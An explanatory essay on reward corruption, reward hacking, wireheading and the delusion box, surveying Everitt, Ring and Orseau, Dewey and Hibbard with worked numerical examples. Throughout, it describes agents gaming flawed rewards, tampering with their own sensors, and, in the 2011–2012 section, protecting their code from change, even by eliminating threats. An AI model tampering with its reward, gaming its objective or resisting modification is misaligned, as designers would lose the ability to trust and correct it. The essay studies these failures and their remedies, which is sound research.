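# Reward corruption and sensory corruption: the difference between reward and evidence about reward

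## Reward, observed reward and how they come apart

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns from numerical rewards. Reward corruption occurs when the reward the learner receives differs systematically from the reward its designers intended for its situation. Sensory corruption is the type caused by the learner's own circumstances at the time of observation, such as a wet sensor or a garbled message. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, grouped a range of such failures together and defined the problem as learning to optimise the true reward despite possibly corrupt data. Earlier work had mostly dealt with a single case, in which an agent takes over its own reward channel.

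### Learning from reward

In a robot that keeps a house clean, the agent is the part that learns and makes choices. Everything else is the environment, and Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* counts even the robot's motors and sensors as part of it. At each time step, the world is in some state (robot in the kitchen, crumbs on the floor, battery half full), the agent picks an action, the world moves to a new state, and a number called the reward arrives.

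A policy maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward function R(s) gives each state a number. The states, actions, transition function and reward function make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that affects what happens next.

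The agent's objective is cumulative reward, the sum over the whole run. If the robot spends ten steps fetching a mop at a reward of 0 per step and then fifty steps in a clean kitchen at 1 per step, it receives 50 in total. Idling for all sixty steps at 0.3 per step would give it 18. A policy that looks only one step ahead would still idle, because 0.3 is more than the 0 from a step spent fetching the mop.

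At the start, the agent doesn't know the transition function or the reward function. It tries actions, and learning shifts its policy towards those that were followed by high reward. Sutton and Barto describe the resulting tension in their *Introduction*. The agent must exploit what has worked so far, but it must also explore, because actions it has never tried may be better.

Sutton and Barto also state the reward hypothesis, that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a received numerical signal. The word "received" is important here.

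### Three things under one word

People commonly use "reward" to mean what the designers want, the scorer that turns events into a number, or the number that reaches the agent. The designers of the house robot want a clean house. The scorer might be a program that counts dirty patches in a camera image, or a person with a handset. The number is whatever value ends up in the agent's memory at that step. What the designers want determines the true reward of a state, which Everitt and colleagues write as ṙ. The number that reaches the agent is the observed reward, written as r̂.

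The same layers exist in current language models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) points out that developers want helpful conversation and working code but score models with user ratings and unit tests. Training then reinforces whatever scored well.

In a formal MDP, R(s) is at once the goal, the score and the number the agent receives. Sutton and Barto always treat the computation of reward as external to the agent, because it defines the task and so the agent must not be able to change it arbitrarily. They recognize that people can choose rewards badly, and give the example of a chess program that is rewarded for capturing pieces and may learn to capture them even if it loses the game. But their notation cannot represent a well-chosen reward that the agent receives incorrectly.

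A definition cannot guarantee this separation in a built system. Amodei, Olah and colleagues, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), observe that even something as abstract as the score in a board game "must be computed somewhere", in a sensor or a set of transistors, and an agent with a broad enough range of actions could reach that hardware. The same problem arises when humans do the scoring. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a hypothetical traffic system that raises its users' satisfaction by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. Users' preferences are also part of the world, and the system's actions can alter them.

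### Which link fails

Everitt and colleagues describe a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, or overflows a buffer, and sends the observed reward to its maximum. On a scale from 0 to 1, the true reward for standing there is 0 and the observed reward is 1. The designers' goal was sound, and we may suppose the scoring rule was too, but the reward signal was corrupted between the scorer and the agent. The robot doesn't need to plan this. If it wanders into the shower and the observed reward jumps, ordinary learning makes it more likely to return.

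OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but none directly for progress round the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, despite catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way. The agent received the score exactly as the game computed it. The problem was the researchers' assumption that points would reflect their informal goal of finishing the race.

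A gap between the reward an agent optimises (the proxy) and the true reward does harm when it reverses the ranking of two outcomes. Skalse and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), illustrate this with a robot cleaning a house of three rooms. The proxy reward gives 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen together, while the true reward gives 1 for the attic and 2 for the other two rooms together. In this setting, a proxy and a true reward are "hackable" exactly when they rank some pair of room sets in opposite orders. A scorer that added 0.1 to every state would also be wrong, but it would not change any choice between runs of equal length. In the boat example, circling scored more points than racing, although the designers preferred racing. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends logging real task metrics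 separately from the training reward.

The third example is an intelligent agent that hijacks its reward channel and gives itself the maximum reward. As in the shower example, the reward is corrupted between the scorer and the agent, but here the agent causes the corruption. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised learning agents, includes a grid on which one tile lets the agent modify its own sensors so that every later reward registers as the largest integer JavaScript can safely handle, roughly 10¹⁶. The agent cannot earn as much by playing the grid as intended. If its only objective is to maximise the number it receives, stepping on the tile is the correct solution to the problem as posed.

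Everitt and colleagues keep only the two ends of the chain, true reward and observed reward. Their corrupt reward MDP adds to an ordinary MDP a corruption function, which takes a state and its true reward and returns the observed reward. The model omits the scorer, so the lagoon and the shower look alike, with high observed reward and a true reward of 0. This fits the agent's position, because the agent receives only the number and cannot see which link produced it. An engineer needs to know which link failed, because rewriting the score would fix the boat's problem but not a wet sensor.

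### Why averaging does not help

Most reinforcement learning methods already allow for noisy rewards by averaging over repeated readings. Suppose a half-clean kitchen has a true reward of 0.5, and a noisy sensor returns readings that scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The average of 100 independent readings has a standard error of 0.2/√100 = 0.02, and with 10,000 readings it falls to 0.002. In the shower every reading is 1, so the observed reward is a biased estimate of the true reward, and taking more readings doesn't reduce the error. The readings also don't scatter, so the usual sign of a problem is missing.

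Learning makes the problem worse, because the policy seeks high readings and so leads the agent towards states where the error inflates the reward most. If high readings are due to random noise, the agent returns and gets new readings that bring its estimate back down. But when the error is systematic, as with the robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, return visits give the same high reading and confirm the estimate. Nor can the error be assumed to be small. Everitt and colleagues consider a bound on the difference between true and observed reward, but do not adopt it because all their examples violate it.

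### A reading as evidence

An alternative is to treat the number as evidence about the goal rather than as the goal itself. The standard rule for this is Bayesian updating, which can be illustrated with invented figures.

The robot enters the shower for the first time and gets a reading of 1. Either standing there deserves a reward of 1 or it deserves 0. The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before the reading; for a cleaning robot, let the probability that the shower deserves 1 be 0.05. The likelihood is the probability of the reading if a given hypothesis is true. If the shower deserves 1, a reading of 1 is certain. If it deserves 0, a reading of 1 can come only from a fault, and under running water let the chance of a fault be 0.2. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood for each hypothesis and divides by the total:

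P(deserves 1 | reading of 1) = (0.05 × 1) / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.05 / 0.24 ≈ 0.21

The result above, 0.21, is the posterior probability that the true reward is 1. Suppose the robot gets the same reading in a freshly swept kitchen, where the prior is 0.5 and the fault probability is 0.01 because the room is dry. The posterior is then 0.5/0.505, or about 0.99. The reading is 1 in both places, so an agent that maximises readings has no reason to prefer the kitchen. An agent that maximises expected true reward goes to the kitchen, because its expected true reward is about 0.99 there and 0.21 in the other place.

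The calculation also shows how noise differs from systematic error. If the fault occurred independently at each reading, a second reading of 1 in the shower would raise the posterior to 0.57 and a third to 0.87, because the fault is unlikely to recur by chance. But a short circuit persists, so if it caused the first reading, the second is certain to be 1 as well. The second reading is then equally likely under both hypotheses, and the posterior stays at 0.21 however long the robot stands there.

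The weak point is that the 0.05 and the 0.2 did not come from the reading. Somebody had to build in the information that showers are wet and that water damages sensors. Everitt and colleagues point out that a robot that distrusts the shower might bake cakes instead, but for all it can tell, the "cake-reward" is the corrupt one and the shower's reading is correct. They prove that if every pattern of corruption is possible, no learning method can overcome this problem.

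### Wireheading, hacking, corruption, tampering

Researchers use several names for these failures, inconsistently. "Reward hacking" is the broadest common term. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, it covers any way of getting reward that is literally valid but misses the designer's intent, including wireheading. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) keeps this broad sense and divides it into flawed reward signals and under-constrained environments, though it acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. Krakovna and colleagues use "specification gaming" to mean much the same thing, but *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves "hacking" for what models learn in training and "gaming" for what they do in deployment.

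*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) makes a more useful distinction. It uses hacking, corruption and gaming for unintended reward from any cause, and tampering only for cases where the agent inappropriately influences the process that produces its reward. Exploiting a badly written reward function therefore doesn't count as tampering. The paper also subdivides tampering by the part of the process the agent affects. The distinction matters when interpreting evidence. For example, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) groups one study of gaming and one of tampering under reward hacking, and then has to warn that they measured related but distinct phenomena.

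"Wireheading" has the loosest meaning of the four terms. It evokes an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre, as in experiments that Olds and Milner published in 1954, where rats that could stimulate themselves kept pressing the lever and forgot to eat and sleep. *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, an online post, restricts the word to direct interference with the signal that enters the learning algorithm, but a commenter replies that it should also cover tampering with the reward function or its inputs. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists wireheading and reward tampering as separate categories of reward hacking. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) makes wireheading a subset of reward hacking, which fits poorly with its own description of reward hacking as a case where the measurement works as designed.

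The table gives each term one fixed meaning and applies it to the three examples.

| Term | Meaning | Boat race | Shower | Hijacked channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Gaining reward in a way the designers did not intend | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward corruption | Any systematic mismatch between observed and true reward | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sensory corruption | A mismatch that depends on where the agent is when it observes, not on the state whose reward it observes | No | Yes | Yes, if the false readings occur only in the hijacked states |
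| Reward tampering | Inappropriate influence by the agent on the process that produces its reward | No | Borderline | Yes |
| Wireheading | The agent's taking control of its reward channel so that it reports high reward | No | No | Yes |

The shower is a borderline case of tampering because the 2019 definition depends on causes. According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent tampers with its reward function when its influence breaks a condition that the designers relied on for a correct reward. A dry sensor is plausibly such a condition, and the robot itself brings the sensor under the water. Most people would call the first visit an accident. The sensor and the water are the same on the hundredth visit, but by then the false reading has shaped the policy that takes the robot there, and "accident" no longer seems the right word.

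## Agents that can control their own inputs, 2011 to 2012

Ring and Orseau's 2011 conference paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, was an early mathematical treatment of agents that hijack their reward channel. It gives idealised agents a device that rewrites whatever they perceive, and works out which kinds of agent would use it. According to the short article *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that an ideal reinforcement learner would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users tried to train it to do. Ring and Orseau found that the problem extends to agents that receive no reward at all. Two proposed remedies soon followed, one in the same conference volume.

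### The delusion box

The agents are variants of AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement learner that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every computer program that could be generating its observations and discards those that contradict its history. Each remaining program gets a weight of 2^(−length), with length in bits, so a program of 10 bits counts four times as much as one of 12. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward under these weights. No computer could run AIXI, but incomputable agents are useful in theory because only they are certain to find the best strategy. When such an agent goes wrong, the cause is its objective, not a lack of intelligence.

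Ring and Orseau generalise the objective. A utility function u gives a number to any history h of actions and observations, and a horizon function w sets how much each future step counts. The value of taking action a after history h is then

V(h, a) = Σₒ ρ(o | h, a) · [w · u(hao) + max over a′ of V(hao, a′)]

Here ρ(o | h, a) is the probability the agent assigns to observation o, and hao is the history h followed by a and o. For each possible observation, the agent adds the weighted utility of that step to the value of the best action afterwards. All four agents in the paper follow this rule and differ only in u and w.

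The delusion box sits between the world and the agent. The inner environment, which is everything beyond the box, sends an observation oᵉ. The box applies a function d to it, and the agent receives o = d(oᵉ). Each action combines an ordinary action in the inner environment with a program for d. At the start, d passes everything through unchanged. The house robot could program d to output a picture of a spotless kitchen and a reward of 1, whatever the camera shows.

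The agent does not know at first that the box exists. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored long enough to assign the box's existence a probability, P(DB), as high as the argument requires. Nothing can damage the agent in this first setting, so it risks nothing by using the box.

### Four agents

The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and its utility is that reward. It can program the box to set the reward to 1 and leave the rest of the observation alone. Let P(DB) be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r̄ the reward per step it expects without using the box. If it uses the box, it expects at least P(DB) × 1. If it does not, it expects at most P(DB) × r̄ + (1 − P(DB)) × 1, because its reward cannot exceed 1 even if there is no box. The first amount exceeds the second once P(DB) > 1/(2 − r̄). A robot that receives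 0.5 per step for cleaning therefore switches to the box by the time it is 67 percent sure that the box exists, and one that receives 0.9 switches by 91 percent. A higher reward for cleaning delays the switch, but only a reward of 1 per step would rule it out.

The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal. Its utility is 1 at the step when it achieves its goal and 0 at every other step, and each step of delay halves the value. Its weakness is that success depends only on its observations. Suppose that three particular observations in a row count as a clean house, and that cleaning the house takes ten steps. Cleaning is worth 2⁻¹⁰, while faking the three observations is worth at least P(DB) × 2⁻³, where P(DB) is the probability the agent assigns to the box existing. Faking is worth more once P(DB) exceeds 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8 percent, so the agent can give up on cleaning while it still thinks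 the box is very unlikely to exist.

The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. An ideal predictor makes roughly −log₂ ρ(q) errors before it has learned an environment q with prior weight ρ(q), because each error eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates. A complicated world has a tiny prior weight, so the agent makes many errors while learning it. The environments that contain a delusion box have more weight together than the true environment alone. If, to use invented figures, the whole class weighs 2⁻²⁰ and the true environment 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the agent needs about 20 errors to become convinced that there is a box and about 1,000 to learn everything else. After the first 20, it can program the box to output only zeros and predict every later observation correctly.

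The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite aim. Its utility is −ρ(h), so it seeks histories it considered improbable, because those rule out the most candidate environments. The box is of little use for this because the agent wrote the box's program itself and so learns nothing about the world from the output. Fake observations can never reduce the total weight of the remaining environments below that of all environments with a box, whereas real observations can reduce it towards the weight of the true environment.

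This last claim is weaker than the other three. Ring and Orseau argue only that an optimal knowledge-seeking agent, one that already fully knows its environment, "will not consistently use" the box, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They present all their results as "statements" with "arguments", and give proofs only where possible.

Of the three agents that use the box, the reward maximiser falsifies only its reward, so it still sees the world as it is and can go on planning. The other two, the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world. Ring and Orseau think this is closer to human drug use.

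They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. Their argument supports only the narrower claim that this agent does what its utility function specifies. A house robot with the same utility function would experiment on the kitchen and clean it only if cleaning taught it something.

### Agents that can lose their code

In the second half of the paper, the inner environment stores the agent's program and can read and overwrite it. An infinitely fast outside device executes the program. The agent can now also rewrite itself. Ring and Orseau call such agents mortal, because a changed program may no longer pursue the original utility.

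For comparison, they define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step where its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. Such an agent can become very timid. Suppose an environment deletes the code for one step whenever the agent takes action 0, then restores it. After enough deletions, the agent never takes action 0 again, so it will not find out if the environment later stops deleting its code for that action.

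The main result is that a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box can behave exactly like the survival agent. The argument covers a special case in which the agent's code can be only one of two programs, the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output a reward of 0. The original program does best by using the box to get a reward of 1 at every step. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, which is the survival agent's utility function. The argument also requires that the agent can still see the true state of the world, which it can because it falsifies only the reward.

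The result also applies only to an optimal agent that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau only consider it reasonable that a learning agent would come to act in the same way. The result also assumes that damage means total replacement by a simpleton, but real damage takes other forms too. The reasoning still applies to less artificial cases, because an agent that can give itself the maximum reward at every step can do better only by increasing the number of steps.

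The other agents fit the pattern less well. A goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe place to use the box, and Ring and Orseau mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways to find one. Or it might pursue the real goal, if that is not too dangerous. The prediction-seeking agent has to choose between watching for danger, which leads to prediction errors, and predicting perfectly without seeing what might destroy it. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, but survival alone doesn't achieve its goal, because it can survive without learning anything.

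### Dewey's value learner

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, replaced the reward with a utility function U over interaction histories. In notation close to that above, his first agent chooses

a* = argmax over a of Σₕ P₁(h | past, a) · U(h)

where h runs over complete possible futures and P₁ is the probability of each. This looks like the goal-seeking agent that uses the delusion box, and whether it is depends on what U takes into account. A history contains the agent's actions as well as its observations. If U looks only at observations, faked ones are as good as real ones. If it also looks at actions, it can give a low value to any history in which the agent programmed the box.

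Somebody still has to write U. Dewey's second agent is uncertain which utility function is right and learns about it from experience:

a* = argmax over a of Σₕ P₁(h | past, a) · Σ_U U(h) · P₂(U | h)

P₂(U | h) is the probability that U is the right utility function, given everything that happens in h. The agent therefore evaluates each future using the beliefs it would have about its goal in that future.

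The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* explains the rule with a drone that delivers a sandwich to either your home or your workplace. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the drone thinks each destination equally likely to be right, that a correct delivery is worth 1, and that finding out where you are reduces the value by 0.1. Flying straight to your home is worth 0.5. If the drone looks first, it will know the right destination and deliver there, for a value of 0.9. The rule makes learning worthwhile because it weights outcomes by the drone's future beliefs. An agent that evaluated both plans by its present beliefs would value any delivery at 0.5, so looking first would be worth only 0.4 and it would never look.

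The same weighting can also reward the drone for creating false evidence. Suppose it can hold a photograph of you at home in front of its own camera, with a penalty of 0.05. If P₂ treats every image as genuine, the drone becomes certain that home is the right destination, delivers there and expects a value of 0.95, which is more than it expects from looking. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, point out that any scheme for learning values from a signal runs this risk. Dewey's formula allows this error but doesn't require it, since P₂ sees the whole history and a designer could make it disregard images that the drone staged. The designer would need to know in advance which actions corrupt the evidence, and the value reinforcement learning agent of 2016 was an attempt to do without that knowledge.

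### Hibbard's two steps

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), which a journal published in 2012, puts a model of the world between the observations and the utility. First the agent infers the most probable model q from its history of actions and observations. Then it computes utility from the states z of that model:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

The agent never knows the state for certain, so it averages over the possible states.

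In one of Hibbard's examples, a variable s is either true or false. It keeps its value for four time steps and then takes a new random value. The agent sees s through an observation o, and at each time step it guesses what s will be at the next one. It also has a simple delusion box, a switch that lets it set o to any value it chooses. The utility is 1 for a correct guess about "the environment variable that is observed" and 0 for a wrong one.

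During a training period, the agent uses the switch to change o for a step or two, then turns the switch off and finds that o returns to its earlier value. Something other than o must have stored that value, so the learned model needs a separate variable for s, and the phrase in the utility function refers to that variable.

An agent that watches the coin guesses right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. With the switch on, the agent cannot see s and is right half the time. If the utility function had compared the guess with o, the agent could have made o agree with every guess.

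| What the guess must match | Average utility while watching | Average utility with the box on |
|---|---|---|
| The observation o | 0.875 | 1 |
| The variable s in the model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The world, the box and the agent's abilities are the same in both rows. Hibbard notes that his result doesn't contradict Ring and Orseau, whose utility functions depend only on observations.

### Why the motive disappears, and when it returns

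Everitt and Hutter later gave a short proof of the general point. They split the state of the world into an inner state š, such as the position on a chessboard, and the condition d of the agent's sensors. If utility depends only on š, then

V(a) = Σ over š and d of B(š, d | a) · u(š) = Σ over š of B(š | a) · u(š)

where B is the agent's probability for the result of action a. The sensors drop out of the sum. Two actions that lead to the same position have the same value even if one of them also rewires the sensors to report a win, so the agent gains nothing from the rewiring.

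Strictly, this makes the agent indifferent to self-delusion, not averse to it. Hibbard's coin example adds a reason for aversion: if an agent can't see its environment, it guesses badly. That reason depends on uncertainty, since, as Hibbard acknowledges, an agent that has learned an accurate model of a deterministic world can predict everything and gains nothing from further observation.

Defining utility over states of the world does not by itself stop an agent from tampering with its sensors, because the sensors are part of the world. Everitt and Hutter construct a utility function that takes a state and returns the reward that the sensors in that state would report. This is a valid function of the world state, but an agent that maximises it rewires its sensors at once. The chess agent is protected because its utility function leaves the sensors out. Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter that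 his own utility functions differ in spirit from theirs, although they believe that a similar argument holds for both.

An agent that can modify itself might replace its utility function with one that the box satisfies. Hibbard proves that it will not, provided that it changes itself only for a strict improvement. The agent judges any new policy by its current utility function, and by that standard its current policy is already the best. Researchers applied this idea to reward functions from 2019. The proof also assumes that the environment cannot read or write the agent's program. Ring and Orseau's survival result drops that assumption, so the proof does not apply there.

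Two years after his paper, Hibbard gave a personal version of the argument in a note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013). He wrote that he does not become a methamphetamine addict because he cares about his health and his wife now and can foresee that addiction would stop him from valuing them.

### The experience machine

Philosophers had discussed a similar choice for decades. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines a tank in which electrodes give people any experience they desire, such as writing a great novel, while they believe it is really happening. He thinks we would not plug in for life, because we want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than one people have made. Everitt and Hutter argue that a reinforcement-learning agent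 would enter the machine but a utility agent would not.

The choices are parallel, but the reasons are less so. Nozick later wrote that connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it. A utility agent stays out only because its utility function scores the outside world, and it would go in if it had the sensor-reading function just described. The situation inside also differs, because Nozick's subject has forgotten the tank, whereas the reward maximiser keeps its view of the world and can detect that its reward is false.

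*Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) uses the comparison to argue that the delusion box is nothing new, because anyone who holds that only good feelings count must already accept the machine. It also objects to Ring and Orseau calling the behaviour undesirable, since the agent may not find the "true" environment rewarding. But Ring and Orseau grant that from its own perspective the agent "is just doing its job". The behaviour is undesirable to the designers, who wanted, for example, a clean house or a won game.

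### What utility over the world requires

Others soon accepted the remedy. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* sets reinforcement learners aside as liable to wirehead and, citing Dewey and Hibbard, assumes that advanced AI will have a utility function over states of affairs. Such an agent avoids the delusion box only if its designers can meet several requirements that do not apply to a reward maximiser.

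Designers must first be able to write the utility function down. This is easy for chess, where a winning position gets 1 and a losing one gets −1. Everitt and Hutter give "make humans happy" as an example of a goal that is not easy to write down. An error in the utility function does damage even if the agent does not delude itself because, as Soares observes in *The Value Learning Problem*, a machine acts as programmed, and what people formally specify can be a poor match for what they intend.

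The agent also needs an accurate model. Hibbard did not consider this a special weakness, since an agent with a bad model has simpler ways to fail. His example was that he might shoot himself if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer. But some modelling errors bring back the problem the model was supposed to solve. In the coin example, the agent separates s from o only because it experimented with the switch. Without those experiments, the two would always have agreed, a simpler model could have treated them as one variable, and the utility function would have applied to the reading.

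Finally, the terms in the utility function have to be matched to structures in the model the agent has learned. Hibbard gives the example of a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent must match "John Smith" and "healthy" to structures in its model, and it may find no match or several. Hibbard leaves this problem to existing research on recognising people and objects. Everitt and Hutter are less confident, because designers may be unable to interpret the agent's internal states, for example in a neural network, which would make it hard to define a utility function over them.

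Hibbard concedes that his method is impossible when the designers know nothing about the environment. He adds that using a reward signal doesn't avoid this problem, because anyone who relies on one assumes that the environment gives the agent accurate information about what it should do, which is already significant knowledge. Everitt and Hutter stress one practical advantage of reward. A person can reward a robot in proportion to how satisfied they are with the kitchen, without defining "clean" or knowing how the robot represents dirt.

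## Learning an unknown goal from reward as evidence, 2016

In 2016, Everitt and Hutter proposed value reinforcement learning as a way to keep the convenience of reward without giving the agent a motive to wirehead, or take over its own sensors. The agent starts with a range of candidate utility functions, one of which is true, and treats each reward as evidence about which one it is. They proved that, with this change alone, the agent chooses the same actions as an ordinary reward maximiser. The motive to wirehead disappears only when a further rule restricts which actions the agent may take.

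### From true utility to observed reward

The model includes a principal, the person or program that judges the agent's work. The principal's true utility function u* gives a number to every state of the world. The agent takes an action a, which leads to a state s, and the principal issues the inner reward ř = u*(s). This is the true reward of the state. The agent never sees it, and instead receives the observed reward

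r = d(ř)

where d is the delusion function. If the sensors work, d returns the number unchanged. If the agent has jammed its reward sensor at 1, d returns 1 for every inner reward. Ring and Orseau's agents programmed their delusion box directly. Here d is part of the state, so any movement that damages a sensor can change it. To keep the model small, Everitt and Hutter let the agent take only one action and receive one reward.

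The agent has two beliefs about that reward. The first, B, predicts the reward the agent will observe, including any effect of delusion. It consists of B(s | a), the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s), the probability of observing r in that state. Model-based reinforcement learners, which plan with a learned model of the world, already need such a belief.

The second, C, is about the goal. It starts from a prior C(u), the probability that candidate u is the true utility function. From this follows the probability that the reward in state s would be r if it reported true utility:

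C(r | s) = Σᵤ C(u) · [u(s) = r]

The square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the total probability of the candidates that give state s the utility r.

Suppose a chess agent has rewired its sensors to report a win. It can predict a reading of 1 with certainty, so B(1 | s) = 1. If it has no idea which positions are wins and there are three possible rewards, C(1 | s) may be only 1/3. Everitt and Hutter assume that B and C agree in every state without a delusion, so a disagreement is a sign of corruption that the agent can detect without examining its sensors.

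### Why calling reward "evidence" changes nothing

When the reward arrives, the agent updates its belief about the goal by Bayes' rule:

C(u | s, r) = C(u) · [u(s) = r] / C(r | s)

The rule properly applies to the inner reward, but the agent sees only r, so it puts r in the place of ř and updates as though the reading were sound. It then values an action by the utility it expects to assign to the outcome after the update:

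V(a) = Σₛ Σᵣ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · Σᵤ C(u | s, r) · u(s)

As in Dewey's value learner, the agent judges each future by the beliefs it would have there.

The equivalence proof concerns the last sum. After a reading of r in state s, every candidate with u(s) ≠ r has probability 0. Each remaining candidate gives s a utility of exactly r, and their probabilities add up to 1, so the last sum equals r. Substituting this gives

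V(a) = Σₛ Σᵣ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · r

which is the expected observed reward. An ordinary reinforcement learner maximises the same quantity, so the two agents rank all actions identically. The proof requires only that some candidate fits each reading the agent might receive, since otherwise the update would divide by zero.

Suppose a house robot has two possible actions. The honest action is to mop the kitchen with a working sensor. The robot believes a mopped kitchen has utility 1 with probability 0.8 and utility 0 otherwise. The deluding action is to leave the kitchen dirty and jam the sensor at 1. The robot believes that state has utility 1 with probability only 0.1, perhaps because a few people don't mind a dirty kitchen.

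If the robot mops, it receives a 1 with probability 0.8 and concludes that mopping was right, or a 0 with probability 0.2 and concludes that mopping was wrong. The value of mopping is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. If it jams the sensor, it always receives a 1. Only candidates that give the dirty kitchen a utility of 1 fit this reading, so the robot becomes sure that its owner wanted a dirty kitchen. The value of jamming is 1, so the robot jams the sensor.

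The update is wrong because the robot knew beforehand that the jammed sensor would show 1 whatever the state's utility, and a reading that is certain under every hypothesis is not evidence for any of them. A Bayesian update that allowed for the jam would leave the probability unchanged at 0.1 × 1 / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.1. Everitt and Hutter consider this remedy in an appendix. If designers could specify how each state distorts the inner reward, the agent could maximise expected inner reward directly, which would probably solve the problem. Everitt and Hutter fear that the distortion is too hard to specify in most settings, because designers often cannot tell from the agent's internal states whether it has altered its sensors.

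One of the paper's examples leads to stranger behaviour. A chess agent believes there is a 2/3 probability that losing has a utility of −1 and a 1/3 probability that it has a utility of 1. A neutral position has a utility of 0 under both hypotheses. The unconstrained agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to 1. A reading of 1 fits only the less likely hypothesis, so the agent expects to be certain afterwards that losing was the aim. A simple reward maximiser would choose the same action, but this agent also forms a false belief about its goal.

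### Consistency-preserving actions

To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter restrict the agent to consistency-preserving actions. An action a is consistency-preserving if, for every state s that it might lead to and every reward r,

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

The agent may act only where its prediction of the reading matches its belief about the utility. Mopping is allowed because B(1 | s) and C(1 | s) are both 0.8, but jamming the sensor is not, because B(1 | s) is 1 and C(1 | s) is 0.1. The designers don't have to list forbidden actions or tell the robot what jamming is.

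The no-wireheading theorem then takes two steps. First, a permitted action cannot shift the agent's average belief about the goal. The average of the updated probability of candidate u, over the readings the agent expects in state s, is

Σᵣ B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) = Σᵣ C(r | s) · C(u) · [u(s) = r] / C(r | s) = C(u)

The constraint allows C(r | s) to replace B(r | s), the two copies of C(r | s) cancel, and exactly one value of r satisfies u(s) = r. Second, substituting C(u) for the averaged belief in the value formula gives

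V(a) = Σₛ Σᵤ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

The reward r no longer appears. The agent ranks its permitted actions by the utility it expects from the states they lead to, using its beliefs from before the reading arrives, so it gains nothing by changing the reading.

| | Mop the kitchen | Jam the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| C: probability that the state has utility 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B: probability of a reading of 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
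| Value to the unconstrained agent | 0.8 | 1 |
| Consistency-preserving? | Yes | No |

The robot can still learn under this constraint. After mopping, its probability that a mopped kitchen has utility 1 rises to 1 or falls to 0, and only the average over both outcomes stays at 0.8. In Everitt and Hutter's analogy, deciding to look inside a fridge should not change your belief about whether there is milk, but seeing milk should. Self-delusion is like looking inside while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

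Dropping the constraint and having the agent maximise the final formula directly would work for a single action but not over many steps. With a fixed C(u), the agent would never learn. If the designers instead updated C(u) after each reward and the agent maximised whatever it currently believed, its goal would change from step to step. The agent would then have a reason to prevent its later self from learning, or even to remove its own ability to learn. The full value formula avoids this because it judges outcomes by future beliefs.

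### What the constraint lets through and shuts out

Consistency is a weaker condition than the absence of delusion. Suppose the robot thinks that a tidy bedroom has utility 1 with probability 0.5, and that it can cross two wires so that the sensor shows 0 for 1 and 1 for 0. Each reading still has a probability of 0.5, so B and C agree and the action counts as consistent. But either reading will lead the robot to the wrong conclusion about the bedroom.

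Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that some delusions pass, and in their chess example they list a sensor stuck at 0 and one that swaps 1 and −1. But by their definition, these pass only in the neutral position, where the reading is 0 with or without the fault. In the lost position, the agent gives −1 a probability of 2/3 and 1 a probability of 1/3, so the probabilities no longer match after the swap. Their conclusion still holds, because losing with a working sensor is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the agent prefers the neutral position, which is worth 0.

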